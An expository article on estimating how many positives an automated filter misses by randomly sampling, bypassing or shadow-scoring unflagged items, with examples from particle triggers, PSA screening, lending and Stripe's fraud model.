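# Estimating how much an automated filter misses by reserving a random unfiltered sample

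## What a miss rate is and why a filter's own records cannot show it

An automated filter is a rule or program that sorts incoming items into flagged and unflagged groups and treats the two differently. A spam filter diverts the mail it flags, and a bank's fraud model holds up the payments it flags. The electronics around a particle detector, which physicists call a trigger, instead save only the collisions they flag. All of these filters make mistakes in both directions. Wrongly flagged items tend to be discovered, because somebody handles the flagged pile or a customer with a frozen card calls the bank. Items the filter should have flagged but didn't are harder to notice, because they sit in a much larger pile that nobody was planning to look at.

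The filter's miss rate is the share of wanted items that slip through in this way. To estimate it, an operator can set aside a random share of the inputs regardless of the filter's decisions, have someone judge them independently, and infer the miss rate from the results. Versions of this method exist in particle physics, medicine, fraud detection, legal document review, content moderation and the monitoring of AI systems. Every version takes time and money, so the first question is why the operator can't get the miss rate from the filter's own records.

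### The four outcomes and the rates built from them

Call an item a positive if it truly is what the filter looks for, whatever the filter made of it. Suppose 1,000,000 items arrive and 1,000 of them are positives. The filter flags 10,000 items, and 800 of those are positives. Subtraction fills in the rest:

| | Positive | Not positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
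| Unflagged | 200 | 989,800 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Statisticians call the four inner cells true positives (800), false positives (9,200), false negatives (200) and true negatives (989,800). The false negatives are the misses. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a guide for lawyers who must search a client's files for documents the other side has requested, uses the same kind of table to calculate recall, precision and prevalence. Two more rates can be calculated from the table.

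| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses / all positives | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Recall | flagged positives / all positives | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Precision | flagged positives / all flagged items | 800 / 10,000 = 8% |
| Elusion rate | misses / all unflagged items | 200 / 990,000 ≈ 0.02% |
| Prevalence | all positives / all items | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |

Recall and miss rate always add up to one. Physicists say efficiency where lawyers say recall, and doctors say sensitivity.

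The table omits plain accuracy, the share of all items that the filter sorts correctly, because it is nearly useless when positives are rare. The example filter is 99.06% accurate, but a filter that flags nothing would be 99.9% accurate. The problem also matters in law, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should read it as precision and recall. To show why, they built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones.

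A miss rate also depends on what counts as a positive. *Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis* (2009) defines a trigger's efficiency as the fraction of events it accepts from an unbiased sample of events that satisfy a chosen analysis selection. The efficiency can therefore change with the selection even when the trigger stays the same. So a filter has a separate miss rate for each definition of a positive, and a spam filter that misses 2% of advertisements could miss 60% of targeted fraud.

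A miss rate also depends on which stages of the process it covers. In legal review, a keyword search often selects documents that human reviewers then read, and Grossman and Cormack (2020) point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that the losses multiply. If the search finds 70% of the relevant documents and the reviewers recognise 70% of those, the whole process finds 49%. The paper cites a 2013 case over hip implants in which a court thought the process had missed comparatively few documents, although the estimate before it, about 60% recall, covered only the search. In the running example, the 20% miss rate likewise covers only the filter. If reviewers overlook 80 of the 800 positives it flags, the whole process misses 280 in 1,000.

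### What the log contains

An operator has only the filter's log, without the true labels in the table. The log gives the 10,000 flagged items and, by subtraction from the traffic, the 990,000 that passed. If someone reviews the flagged items accurately, the operator also learns that 800 are positives, which gives the precision of 8%. But the log can't show how many positives the filter missed, because it records missed positives and harmless items the same way, as items that passed. If it also keeps the filter's scores, the operator can rank the unflagged items by how suspicious they look, but still can't tell which are positives.

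The Future Society/IEEE draw the same distinction. The sizes of the flagged and unflagged piles are known once the filter has been applied, but estimating the number of relevant documents in each takes extra work, because people have to read a sample from both. Operators have an everyday reason to read documents in the flagged pile, but no reason to read the unflagged ones unless they want to know the miss rate.

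The rows below show how much the missing number matters. Each describes a different scenario, but in all of them the log contains the same 10,000 flags and review finds the same 800 positives.

| Misses | Prevalence | Elusion rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 20% |
| 800 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 50% |
| 7,200 | 0.80% | 0.73% | 90% |

Nothing in the flagged pile, however carefully anyone studies it, favours one row over another. Precision is 8% throughout.

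People nevertheless read high precision as a sign of thoroughness. The classic demonstration is a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, which Grossman and Cormack describe. Lawyers and paralegals searched the documents of a case about a train accident, on 51 separate topics, and kept refining their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so their results looked good to them. Later tests of keyword searching in the TREC Legal Track, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, put average recall at 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. The 2006 figure is well above Blair and Maron's 20%, so recall varies, but searchers' tendency to overestimate it seems more consistent. In another experiment that Grossman and Cormack cite, most searchers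 reported finding 51 to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

A recall figure from laboratory tests can be used to estimate a filter's misses in the field only if the positives there resemble the ones in the test set. If they do, and the tests put recall at 80%, then 800 flagged positives imply 1,000 positives in all, and so 200 misses. *How much malware is out there, anyway?*, a post by the security company Sophos, describes the problem for a deployed malware detector, where even the flagged files mostly lack labels. A catch rate of 90% means about 100 misses if customers receive 1,000 malicious files and about 10,000 if they receive 100,000, and the detector's verdicts don't directly show how many they received. Sophos estimated the error rates from files that did have labels, then simulated which levels of malware would have produced the number of detections it saw.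 For one week in May 2020, the 95% interval for malware's share of all files ran from 0.06% to 0.6%.

### Miss rate and elusion rate

The 200 misses are 20% of the positives and 0.02% of the unflagged items. Authors use "false negative rate" for both figures. Sophos use it for the first, the miss rate, which is the complement of the catch rate. Wei and colleagues use it for the second, the share of violations among the posts that remain visible after moderation. Lawyers call the second figure elusion. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population, and Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the user documentation for a widely sold review program, has nearly the same definition. But elsewhere Relativity write that elusion "only measures the false negative rate", so they also use that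 phrase for the second figure.

In the keyword experiment by Wei and colleagues, 4.1% of the comments that got past the filter were toxic. They call this the false negative rate, a term that usually means the miss rate. The miss rate, the share of toxic comments that got past the filter, was about 67%. They convert correctly between the two, so their results are sound, but a reader who mistakes the 4.1% for the miss rate will think the filter catches about 96 of every 100 toxic comments.

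The exact relation is

elusion rate = miss rate × (all positives / all unflagged items).

When the filter flags only a small part of the traffic, the fraction in brackets is close to the prevalence. The elusion rate in the running example is therefore about 20% × 0.1%, or 0.02%. When positives are rare, the elusion rate is tiny however well or badly the filter works. In this example, a filter that flags nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.1%, even though its miss rate would be 100%.

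Very different filters can also have the same elusion rate. With the same 10,000 flags and 200 misses, the miss rate is 2% if 9,800 of the flagged items are positives and 80% if only 50 are. Elusion is 0.02% in both cases. In *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, Lee and Podolny warn their fellow lawyers that a low elusion rate may show that a search was good enough, but in a collection with few relevant documents it may also be compatible with a search that needs fixing. The miss rate is the number of misses (elusion times the number of unflagged items) divided by the total of misses and flagged positives, so calculating it requires reviewed counts from both the flagged and unflagged items.

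### Filters that discard and filters that block

What the operator can still find out afterwards depends on what happens to each pile, and here triggers and spam filters part ways.

At the Large Hadron Collider, the proton accelerator at CERN, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, and no experiment there can store everything. *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) describes how ATLAS, one of the collider's two general-purpose detectors, selects what to keep. Custom electronics cut the rate to about 100,000 events a second, software cuts it to about 3,000 in the main physics stream, and only events that pass go to permanent storage. Detector signals wait in a pipeline for the first decision, which was designed to take less than 2.5 millionths of a second, according to *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2010* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2011). *Model-independent searches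 and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) says of CMS, the other general-purpose detector, that "an event rejected online can never be recovered".

Such a filter deletes its own misses. In the running example, the 800 and the 9,200 stay on disk, but the 200 misses and the 989,800 other discarded items are recorded only as a total of 990,000. Nobody can go back through the discarded items to count the misses. Physicists can run a simulated trigger on simulated collisions, including ones that the real trigger would have discarded, and *The terascale tutorial* (2024) recommends this. It also lists trigger efficiency among the dominant experimental uncertainties. However, a simulation covers only the processes that somebody thought to simulate, so it is weakest on the most surprising misses.

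ALICE, another detector at the same collider, waits longer before deleting data. Pucillo (2026), in *The ALICE asynchronous software trigger processing for LHC Run 3*, reports that the full proton data would need about 600 petabytes of long-term storage, more than the experiment has. ALICE first writes compressed data to a disk buffer, reconstructs the collisions in full, and only then selects fewer than one in 1,000 of them. It keeps the stretches of detector data around those collisions, about 4.5% of the original volume, and replaces the original files with these smaller ones. The target is to process a week of data within four weeks. During that time, someone could still search the original data for collisions the filter missed. After that, the misses are gone, as they are at ATLAS.

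A blocking filter stops what it flags and lets the rest through, so the items it misses remain available but unlabelled. A missed toxic comment is still on the page, and missed spam is still in the inbox. In the running example, the operator still holds all 990,000 unflagged items but doesn't know which 200 are positives. Someone can review some or all of the unflagged items whenever there is money for it.

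When a filter blocks items, the flagged ones can be hard to check. If an item's content is enough to show whether it was flagged correctly, as with a quarantined e-mail, a reviewer can check it after it is blocked, provided that somebody kept a copy. Outsiders often have no copy. When Wei and colleagues estimated how thoroughly six Reddit forums removed personal attacks, they could sample the visible comments, but the records of removed ones were incomplete. They had to assume that every removal was correct, which makes their recall figures upper bounds. Recall was at most about 10% in a politics forum and 84% in a legal-advice forum. The 84% figure is probably well above the true recall, because the moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic.

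Some filters can be checked only against a later event, which blocking prevents. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes it as the absence of an outcome when the decision is to reject. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adds the example of bail, where a court sees whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. In medical testing, by contrast, the unflagged cases lack outcomes, because patients whom no rule flags for a test get no diagnosis, though they can still come back for one.

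In lending, the misses can be observed and the correctly flagged cases cannot, which reverses the running example. Suppose the positives are borrowers who would default, and the bank refuses the 10,000 applicants it flags. The bank eventually sees the 200 misses, because those borrowers fail to repay, but it cannot observe the 800 would-be defaulters it refused. With no other information, the number of would-be defaulters among the refused could be anything from zero to 10,000. So even after counting every miss, the bank knows only that its miss rate, 200 divided by 200 plus that number, is between about 2% and 100%. Valdrighi and colleagues likewise let the probability that a rejected applicant would repay lie anywhere between zero and one, unless the lender knows something more.

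The arrangement therefore determines when the operator has to act. The operator of a blocking filter can usually label the unflagged items later. The operator of a trigger has to take the random sample from the stream before the trigger discards anything, and the bank has to lend to some applicants it would have rejected.

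## How error rates go wrong when only selected items are checked

Most operators already have labels for some unflagged items. Users complain about spam that reached their inboxes, and doctors order biopsies for patients who tested normal but have worrying symptoms. A miss rate calculated by pooling these labels with those from flagged items is usually far too low, because flagged items are more likely to be labeled.

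Suppose that reviewers in the running example check half of the flagged items and 5% of the unflagged ones, choosing at random within each pile. On average they find this:

| | Items | Checked | Positives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 49,500 | 10 |

The filter missed 200 of 1,000 positives, so its true miss rate is 20%. Reviewers had a 50% chance of finding each of the 800 flagged positives but only a 5% chance of finding each miss, and they found 400 flagged positives and 10 misses. The miss rate among the positives they found is therefore 10/410, or 2.4%. If they had checked no unflagged items, the apparent miss rate would have been zero.

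### Verification bias in medicine

In medicine this error is called verification bias. The definitive examination for a disease is often expensive or invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients who have tested positive on a cheaper test. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, describes a hypothetical study of 1,000 people in which 100 have the disease and the test detects 80 of them. If everyone who tests positive gets the definitive examination, but only a tenth of the others do, the study finds all 80 detected cases but only 2 of the 20 missed ones. Sensitivity, or recall, then appears to be 98% when it is 80%.

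The same study underestimates the test's specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Specificity is 90% but appears to be 47%, because most healthy people tested negative and never had the examination.

Precision and the elusion rate are still correct, because each uses only one pile. In the running example, precision is 400/5,000, or 8%, and the elusion rate is 10/49,500, or 0.02%, which are the true values. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that these rates go wrong too if doctors also use other information about the patient to decide who gets the examination.

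### The Begg and Greenes correction

Since the rates within each pile survive, an analyst can use them to rebuild the miss rate. Begg and Greenes published the standard method in 1983. It scales up the positives found in each pile to the size of the whole pile:

estimated flagged positives = flagged items × (positives found among them / number checked)

estimated misses = unflagged items × (positives found among them / number checked)

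miss rate = estimated misses / (estimated flagged positives + estimated misses).

In the running example, the first line gives 10,000 × 400/5,000 = 800 and the second gives 990,000 × 10/49,500 = 200. The estimated miss rate is therefore 200/1,000, or 20%, which is correct.

The correction can greatly change a result. Alonzo applies it to a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound examination of the heart under strain, in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Only 78 of them had coronary angiography, the definitive examination of the arteries. Of the 80 patients with a positive ultrasound, 50 had angiography, and 43 of those had the disease. Of the 407 with a negative ultrasound, 28 had angiography, and 15 of those had the disease. The raw sensitivity is 43/58, or 74%. Applying each group's disease rate to all its patients gives about 69 detected cases and 218 missed ones, so the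 corrected sensitivity is 24%. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the same method makes a smaller correction, lowering the estimated sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86%.

The method assumes that, within each pile, an item's chance of being checked doesn't depend on whether it is a positive. That holds in the running example, where the reviewers chose items at random, but is much less plausible in the heart study. More than half of the 28 patients who had angiography despite a negative ultrasound had the disease, and the correction assumes the same proportion among the 379 who didn't have angiography. Doctors presumably sent the patients who looked most ill for angiography. If so, the disease was rarer among the rest, and the true sensitivity was higher than 24%.

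The estimated miss rate can be too high or too low. Suppose the reviewers in the running example choose which unflagged items to check partly by following up user complaints. They still check 49,500 items but find 40 misses instead of 10, which gives an estimated 800 misses and a miss rate of 50%. If instead the misses look innocuous and reviewers tend to skip them, they might find only 5, which gives an estimated miss rate of 11%. An operator who saw only one of these results could not tell that it was wrong.

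### What happened when men with normal PSA had biopsies

The PSA test for prostate cancer measures the blood concentration of a protein called prostate-specific antigen. Doctors traditionally recommended a biopsy when the concentration exceeded 4.0 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml), so they had little evidence about cancer in men below that level. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which ran at 221 American centres from 1993 to 2003, provided some of that evidence. After seven years, its doctors recommended a biopsy to every participant who hadn't already been diagnosed with cancer, whatever his PSA.

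In the trial's placebo group, 2,950 men had a biopsy even though their PSA had never exceeded 4.0 and their rectal examinations had always been normal. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of these men, or 15.2%. The rate was 26.9% among men with a PSA between 3.1 and 4.0, and 6.6% among those at 0.5 or below. Of the 449 cancers, 67 were high-grade, meaning the cells looked abnormal enough to suggest more aggressive disease.

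The 15.2% is an elusion rate, so calculating the miss rate also requires counting the cancers in men the test flagged. In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues used data from 5,587 men in the placebo group who had at least one biopsy, 1,225 of whom had cancer. At a cutoff of 4.1, the test's sensitivity was 20.5%, so it missed about four cancers in five. Lowering the cutoff to 1.1 raised sensitivity to 83.4%, but the test then flagged 61% of the men without cancer.

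*Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* reports an uncorrected sensitivity of 86.3% at a PSA cutoff of 4, using data from a Finnish screening trial. The calculation included cancers in men with a PSA below 3 only if they were diagnosed before the next screening round, and there were only 40 such cancers among 17,890 men.

Verification bias explains only part of the gap between 86% and 20%. The American trial admitted only men with a PSA of 3.0 or less at the start, which excluded many men the test would have flagged and so probably lowered its sensitivity. The two figures also use different definitions of a positive. A cancer that a biopsy can find may never cause symptoms, and Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports a caution that cancers in men with lower PSA are less likely to matter clinically. Biopsies also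 miss some cancers, so the trial's count was incomplete. For these reasons, the 20.5% shouldn't be applied to every screening programme. But the trial showed that biopsies often find cancer in men with a "normal" PSA, and doctors couldn't have learned how often by doing more biopsies on men above the cutoff.

### Refused applicants

Lenders face the selective labels problem described earlier. Credit analysts try to fill in refused applicants' missing outcomes with reject inference, which *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2017) describes as using information from unselected items to improve a classifier. In a simple version, the analyst models default among accepted applicants and uses the model to predict how many refused applicants would have defaulted. This assumes that refused applicants would repay as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded characteristics.

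Human judgement can easily break that assumption. In the bank example, the model flags 10,000 applicants, of whom 800 would default, and misses another 200 defaulters. Suppose loan officers interview the flagged applicants and approve 500 who make a good impression, and 10 of those default. Extrapolating from that 2% gives 200 defaulters among the flagged applicants, so the model's miss rate appears to be 200/400, or 50%, when it is actually 200/1,000, or 20%. The officers learned something in the interviews that the bank's records don't contain, so the 500 differ from the other 9,500 even where their files look identical.

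If the bank had instead chosen 500 flagged applicants at random and lent to all of them, it would have expected 40 defaults. Applying that rate of 40/500 to all the flagged applicants gives 800, the right answer, but the bank would have made 30 more bad loans than the officers would have. The payments company Stripe has done something similar by randomly releasing a few of the payments its fraud model would have blocked.

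A lender might learn something about the applicants it usually rejects, without approving any at random, if applications reach its loan officers at random and some officers are more lenient than others. The loans that only the lenient officers would make then give some evidence about riskier applicants. But the lender still has no outcomes for applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses, so it has to guess about them.

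### Comparing classifiers on data that one of them selected

So far the filter has had a fixed threshold, but many filters produce a score, and the operator can move the threshold to trade misses against false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against either the share of non-positives flagged or the specificity. Analysts often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-positive. A useless classifier has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

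Cook shows that the ROC curve changes when a classifier selects its own test data, as when a tax authority audits only the returns that its model flags as suspicious. In one demonstration, a classifier predicted which white wines experts would rate as good. Its AUC (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.83 on all 1,665 test wines. Cook then supposed that the experts had time to taste only the half that the classifier scored highest. On those wines, the AUC was 0.60.

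Selection made the test harder, although the classifier hadn't changed. It removes the poor wines with very low scores, which a good classifier easily identifies. The remaining wines have a narrower range of scores, within which good and poor ones are harder to tell apart.

This is consistent with verification bias, which makes recall look too high. At a fixed threshold, Cook's selection also makes recall look too high, because the good wines in the untasted half are not counted. But the poor wines in that half are not counted either, so the false-alarm rate (the share of poor wines that the classifier wrongly flags) also appears to rise. Under Cook's assumptions, this second effect outweighs the first. If the analyst raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is back where it was, measured recall is lower than it would be on a random sample.

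A different classifier can look more accurate than it is when tested on items the first one selected. Cook simulated a strong classifier with a true AUC of 0.830 and tested it on the half of the items that an equally strong but uncorrelated classifier had ranked highest. Its AUC appeared to be 0.936. In the simulation, the two classifiers together explain nearly everything that makes an item positive, so a non-positive that scores well with the first tends to score very badly with the second, which can easily reject it. The effect was much smaller for a weak classifier, whose apparent AUC was 0.619 compared with a true AUC of 0.590.

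Checking only selected items can mislead an operator who tests a replacement for an old filter on cases the old one selected. In a simulation from the working-paper version of *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2016), a classifier with a true AUC of 0.830 scored only 0.719 on the half of the items it had ranked highest. An equally good candidate could score 0.936 on those items, and the operator would replace the old filter with one that is no better. Correlation between the two classifiers can reverse the bias. When the selection rule combined the tested classifier's own score with another strong signal, the apparent AUC was 0.683.

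### Can a good correction replace random checks?

An operator could still object that random checking is unnecessary because statisticians know how to correct for selection. PSA testing provides a rough test of this objection, because researchers published a correction shortly before the prevention trial's biopsy results came out.

Karr (2003), in *Lowdown on PSA levels*, describes how Rinaa Punglia and her colleagues estimated the probability of cancer in men who had not had a biopsy. They had PSA results for 6,691 men in a screening study in St. Louis, but only 705 of them had been biopsied. The team fitted a regression model to those 705, relating cancer to PSA, age and other recorded factors, and applied it to each of the remaining men. They acknowledged that unrecorded factors might affect both a man's chance of a biopsy and his chance of cancer.

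*PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013) gives the results for men under 60. At the usual cutoff of 4.1, the correction lowered sensitivity from about 43% to 18%, which is close to the trial's 20.5%, although the trial's men were older. It also raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.86, but the trial's AUC was only 0.678 overall and 0.699 for men under 70. So the correction seems to have worked well at that cutoff but badly over the curve as a whole.

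Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, trace the high AUC to the men with the lowest PSA. They infer from the published tables that the biopsies found no cancer in any man under 60 with a PSA below 0.9, a group they put at about 2,300. They estimate that a single cancer in this group would have lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.78. Based on the prevention trial, they think the group might have contained well over 100 cancers.

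The correction can also fail when its assumption is true. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the chance of a definitive examination depended only on the test result, as the Begg and Greenes method requires. The true AUC was 0.750, and about 10% of people had the examination. In five runs on the same data, the examinations found between zero and four cases among people who scored below the median, and the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. It varied this much because the correction multiplies the few missed cases that are found, along with any chance error in their number. The average over 2,000 runs was about right, but a single study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100.

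More checks would reduce that kind of error, but they wouldn't make a false assumption true. Each correction relies on a claim about items that nobody has checked:

| Correction | What it assumes about the unchecked items |
|---|---|
| Begg and Greenes | Within each pile, they contain positives at the same rate as the checked items |
| Regression on recorded characteristics | Nothing outside the records affects both the chance of a check and the chance of being a positive |
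| Zhou's extension of Begg and Greenes | The analyst knows how much likelier a positive is to get checked than a non-positive in the same pile |
| Reject inference, simple version | Refused applicants would repay as often as accepted ones with the same records |
| Cook's inferred ROC curve | The scores and the underlying tendency to be positive follow a joint normal distribution |

Some of these assumptions are better than others. From the tasted half alone, Cook's method estimated the wine classifier's AUC at 0.81, close to the true 0.83. Zhou's method would correct the estimate in the complaints example if the operator knew that reviewers were four times as likely to check a miss as a harmless item, but Alonzo notes that analysts seldom know this ratio. He also describes regression models that can test whether checking depends on disease, though the test is reliable only if the model is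 sound.

Without making any assumptions, an analyst can calculate the full range of answers the data allow, as in the bank example earlier. Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that does this for medical tests. In the heart study, sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%. A range that wide is of little use to a doctor deciding whether to trust a negative result.

Checking a random sample of unflagged items makes the Begg and Greenes assumption true by design. Each miss has the same chance of being checked as any other unflagged item, so even unrecorded factors can't affect the selection. The operator still needs the correction formula to scale up the results. Cronin and Vickers suggest giving the definitive examination to a random sample of people who test negative, but warn that this exposes some healthy people to unnecessary procedures.

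A fixed number of labels can sometimes give a better estimate when the items aren't chosen at random. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018) reports that labelling outliers gave better estimates than labelling at random in simulations where an operator investigates only high-scoring items. That makes sense if misses cluster among items with unusual scores, because an outlier is then more likely than a random item to be a miss. But an operator who labels only outliers learns nothing directly about misses with ordinary scores and has to assume how many there are.

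Random selection also works only if the chosen items get checked. In the prevention trial, about a third of the 8,575 placebo-group men with usable test results never had a biopsy, although the plan was to offer one to every man not yet diagnosed with cancer. Bradley and colleagues report that adjusting for this moved the AUC only from 0.682 to 0.678. The analysts still had to assume that the men without biopsies resembled biopsied men with the same records, but they had to estimate missing results for only about a third of the group, compared with almost nine-tenths for Punglia's team.

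## Setting aside a random share and weighting what it shows

Random selection removes the need to guess about unchecked items, but an operator still has to decide which group to sample from and what to do with the sampled items. Those decisions depend on which count is missing and on whether someone can classify an item by inspecting it. An e-mail provider can estimate how much spam its filter misses by having someone read a random sample of delivered mail, but a bank that reads a random sample of refused loan applications learns very little about who would have repaid.

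### Labelling, bypass and shadow scoring

Operators mostly use one of three designs, or a mixture. The judge in the table is the person, procedure or model whose verdict on an item the operator accepts as true.

| Design | What the operator does | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | Has a judge examine randomly chosen unflagged items | The number of misses |
| Bypass | Suspends the filter's action for randomly chosen items | Whatever that action would have hidden: the flagged positives if the filter blocks them, the misses if it discards them |
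| Shadow scoring | Runs a filter and records its verdicts without acting on them | All four outcome counts for that filter, if the truth about the items comes out |

Random labelling is enough for a spam filter, because a judge can recognise spam by reading it. In the running example, the provider could leave its filter on and have people read a random 99,000 of the 990,000 delivered messages. They would find about 20 spam messages, which implies about 200 among all delivered messages. Reading the quarantined messages would show that the filter caught 800, so the miss rate is about 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Releasing some of the quarantined spam into people's inboxes would not improve this estimate.

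Card fraud is more like lending, because the bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it. Cardholders report missed frauds, but they don't dispute payments that the bank blocked, so the bank can't count the frauds it caught. An analyst could review the blocked payments and guess, but would be relying on much the same information as the model. A bypass lets some of those payments go through so the bank can see whether cardholders dispute them.

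A trigger needs a bypass for the opposite reason, because it discards the events it doesn't flag. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) describes a "transparent mode" in which the system accepts an event without running the trigger. ATLAS can also bypass a single part of a trigger. According to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024), some triggers select electrons or muons as usual but drop every requirement that involves particle tracks. Physicists can then measure how often the track-finding step fails, which they couldn't do on events that had to pass it.

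Shadow scoring suits a filter that isn't blocking anything yet. A bank can score a month of payments with a new model, without using the scores to block any, and compare the scores with the disputes that come in later. However, if an older model is already blocking payments, the bank sees outcomes only for the payments that model allowed. The comparison then has the selection problem that Cook demonstrated with wines, so the bank also needs to let a random share of payments bypass the older model.

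### Weighting each item by its chance of selection

In all these designs, the operator uses the selected items to estimate the number of positives in the whole stream. If each item had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, each positive in the sample stands for 20 in the stream. When the chances differ, an item with selection probability p gets a weight of 1/p, and the estimated number of positives is the sum of the weights of the positives in the sample.

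Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, say that the idea may look obvious in hindsight. It was important because it showed that a sample can give unbiased totals even if some items are much more likely to be selected than others, provided that every item's chance of selection is known and none is zero.

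The proof takes a few lines, and *Unequal probability sampling* sets it out in much this form. Number the items. Let yᵢ be 1 if item i is a positive and 0 if it isn't, so that the true total is T = Σ yᵢ. Let pᵢ be the item's selection probability, and let cᵢ be 1 if the draw selects the item and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then

estimate = Σ cᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum runs over all items, because the ones outside the sample add zero. Over many repeated draws, cᵢ averages pᵢ. The estimate therefore averages

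Σ pᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ = Σ yᵢ = T.

The proof makes no assumption about what the positives look like or how good the filter is. It doesn't require independent draws either, although dependence changes how widely the estimate varies. To count misses instead of all positives, the operator sets yᵢ to 1 only for positives the filter left unflagged.

The Begg and Greenes correction is a special case of this weighting. When reviewers checked half of the flagged items and 5% of the unflagged ones, the weights were 2 and 20. If they had checked both groups at the same rate, the weights would have cancelled, and they could have calculated the miss rate directly from the sample.

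The proof covers totals, but the miss rate is a ratio of two totals, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the bank in the running example sees all 200 missed frauds and releases each flagged payment with a probability of 5%. It will let through about 40 of the 800 frauds it would have blocked, and it multiplies the number it finds by 20. The estimated number of caught frauds averages exactly 800, but the estimated miss rate averages 20.3%, because an undercount raises the ratio by more than an equal overcount lowers it. A single estimate typically differs from the true 20% by about 2.5 percentage points by chance, so a bias of 0.3 points hardly matters. But with a release probability of 0.5%, the bank would let through only about 4 frauds, and the estimated miss rate would average 24.5%.

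### The payments that Stripe released

Michael Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from 2018, explained how Stripe applied this to its fraud model. The model gave every payment a score, and in his example Stripe blocked payments that scored above 50. It then released a random 5% of those. The numbers are invented, as he told the audience:

| Score | Payments | Outcomes seen | Frauds seen | Weight | Estimated frauds |
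|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, so its recall is 0.89 and its miss rate is 11%. Precision needs no weights because it involves only the payments above 50. Of the 5,000 such payments released, 4,000 were frauds, so the estimated precision is 0.80.

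If an analyst forgot the weights, recall would appear to be 4,000/14,000, or 29%. Verification bias made the medical tests look better than they were, but the same mistake makes the model look much worse than it is, because here the flagged payments are the ones with few known outcomes.

Fraud is also far more common in this example, at 9 in 100 payments, than in practice. Stripe's *How we built it* puts the rate at about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million payments would contain about 1,000 frauds, as in the running example, and a 5% release might uncover 40 instead of 4,000.

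### Releasing fewer of the highest scorers

If Stripe released 5% of all payments above the threshold, it would often lose money on payments that score 100 and learn little, because those are almost certainly fraudulent. A payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommends lowering the release probability as the score rises, to perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at a score of 100. For each payment, the system looks up the probability for its score, draws a random number, and releases the payment if the number is below the probability.

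The analysis then depends on good records. Stripe logged each payment's identity, its score, its release probability, what the model would have done and what the system did. The outcome came later. Without the logged probability, an analyst would have to work out which version of the release rule was in force when the payment arrived, and would get the weight wrong if anyone had changed the rule without noting it. Manapat shows the calculation on a handful of payments:

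| Score | Release probability | Went through | Fraud | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | No | Unknown | – |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Yes | No | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The frauds have a total weight of 6, and 5 of that lies above the threshold of 50, so estimated recall is 5/6, or 0.83. The payments above the threshold have a total weight of 9, so estimated precision is 5/9, or 0.56. The same log also gives estimates for thresholds that Stripe never used. At 62, recall would still be 0.83 and precision would be 1. At 40, recall would be 1 and precision 0.6. Five payments are too few to act on, but with millions Stripe could test any number of candidate models on one log, whereas a live trial compares only the models that are running.

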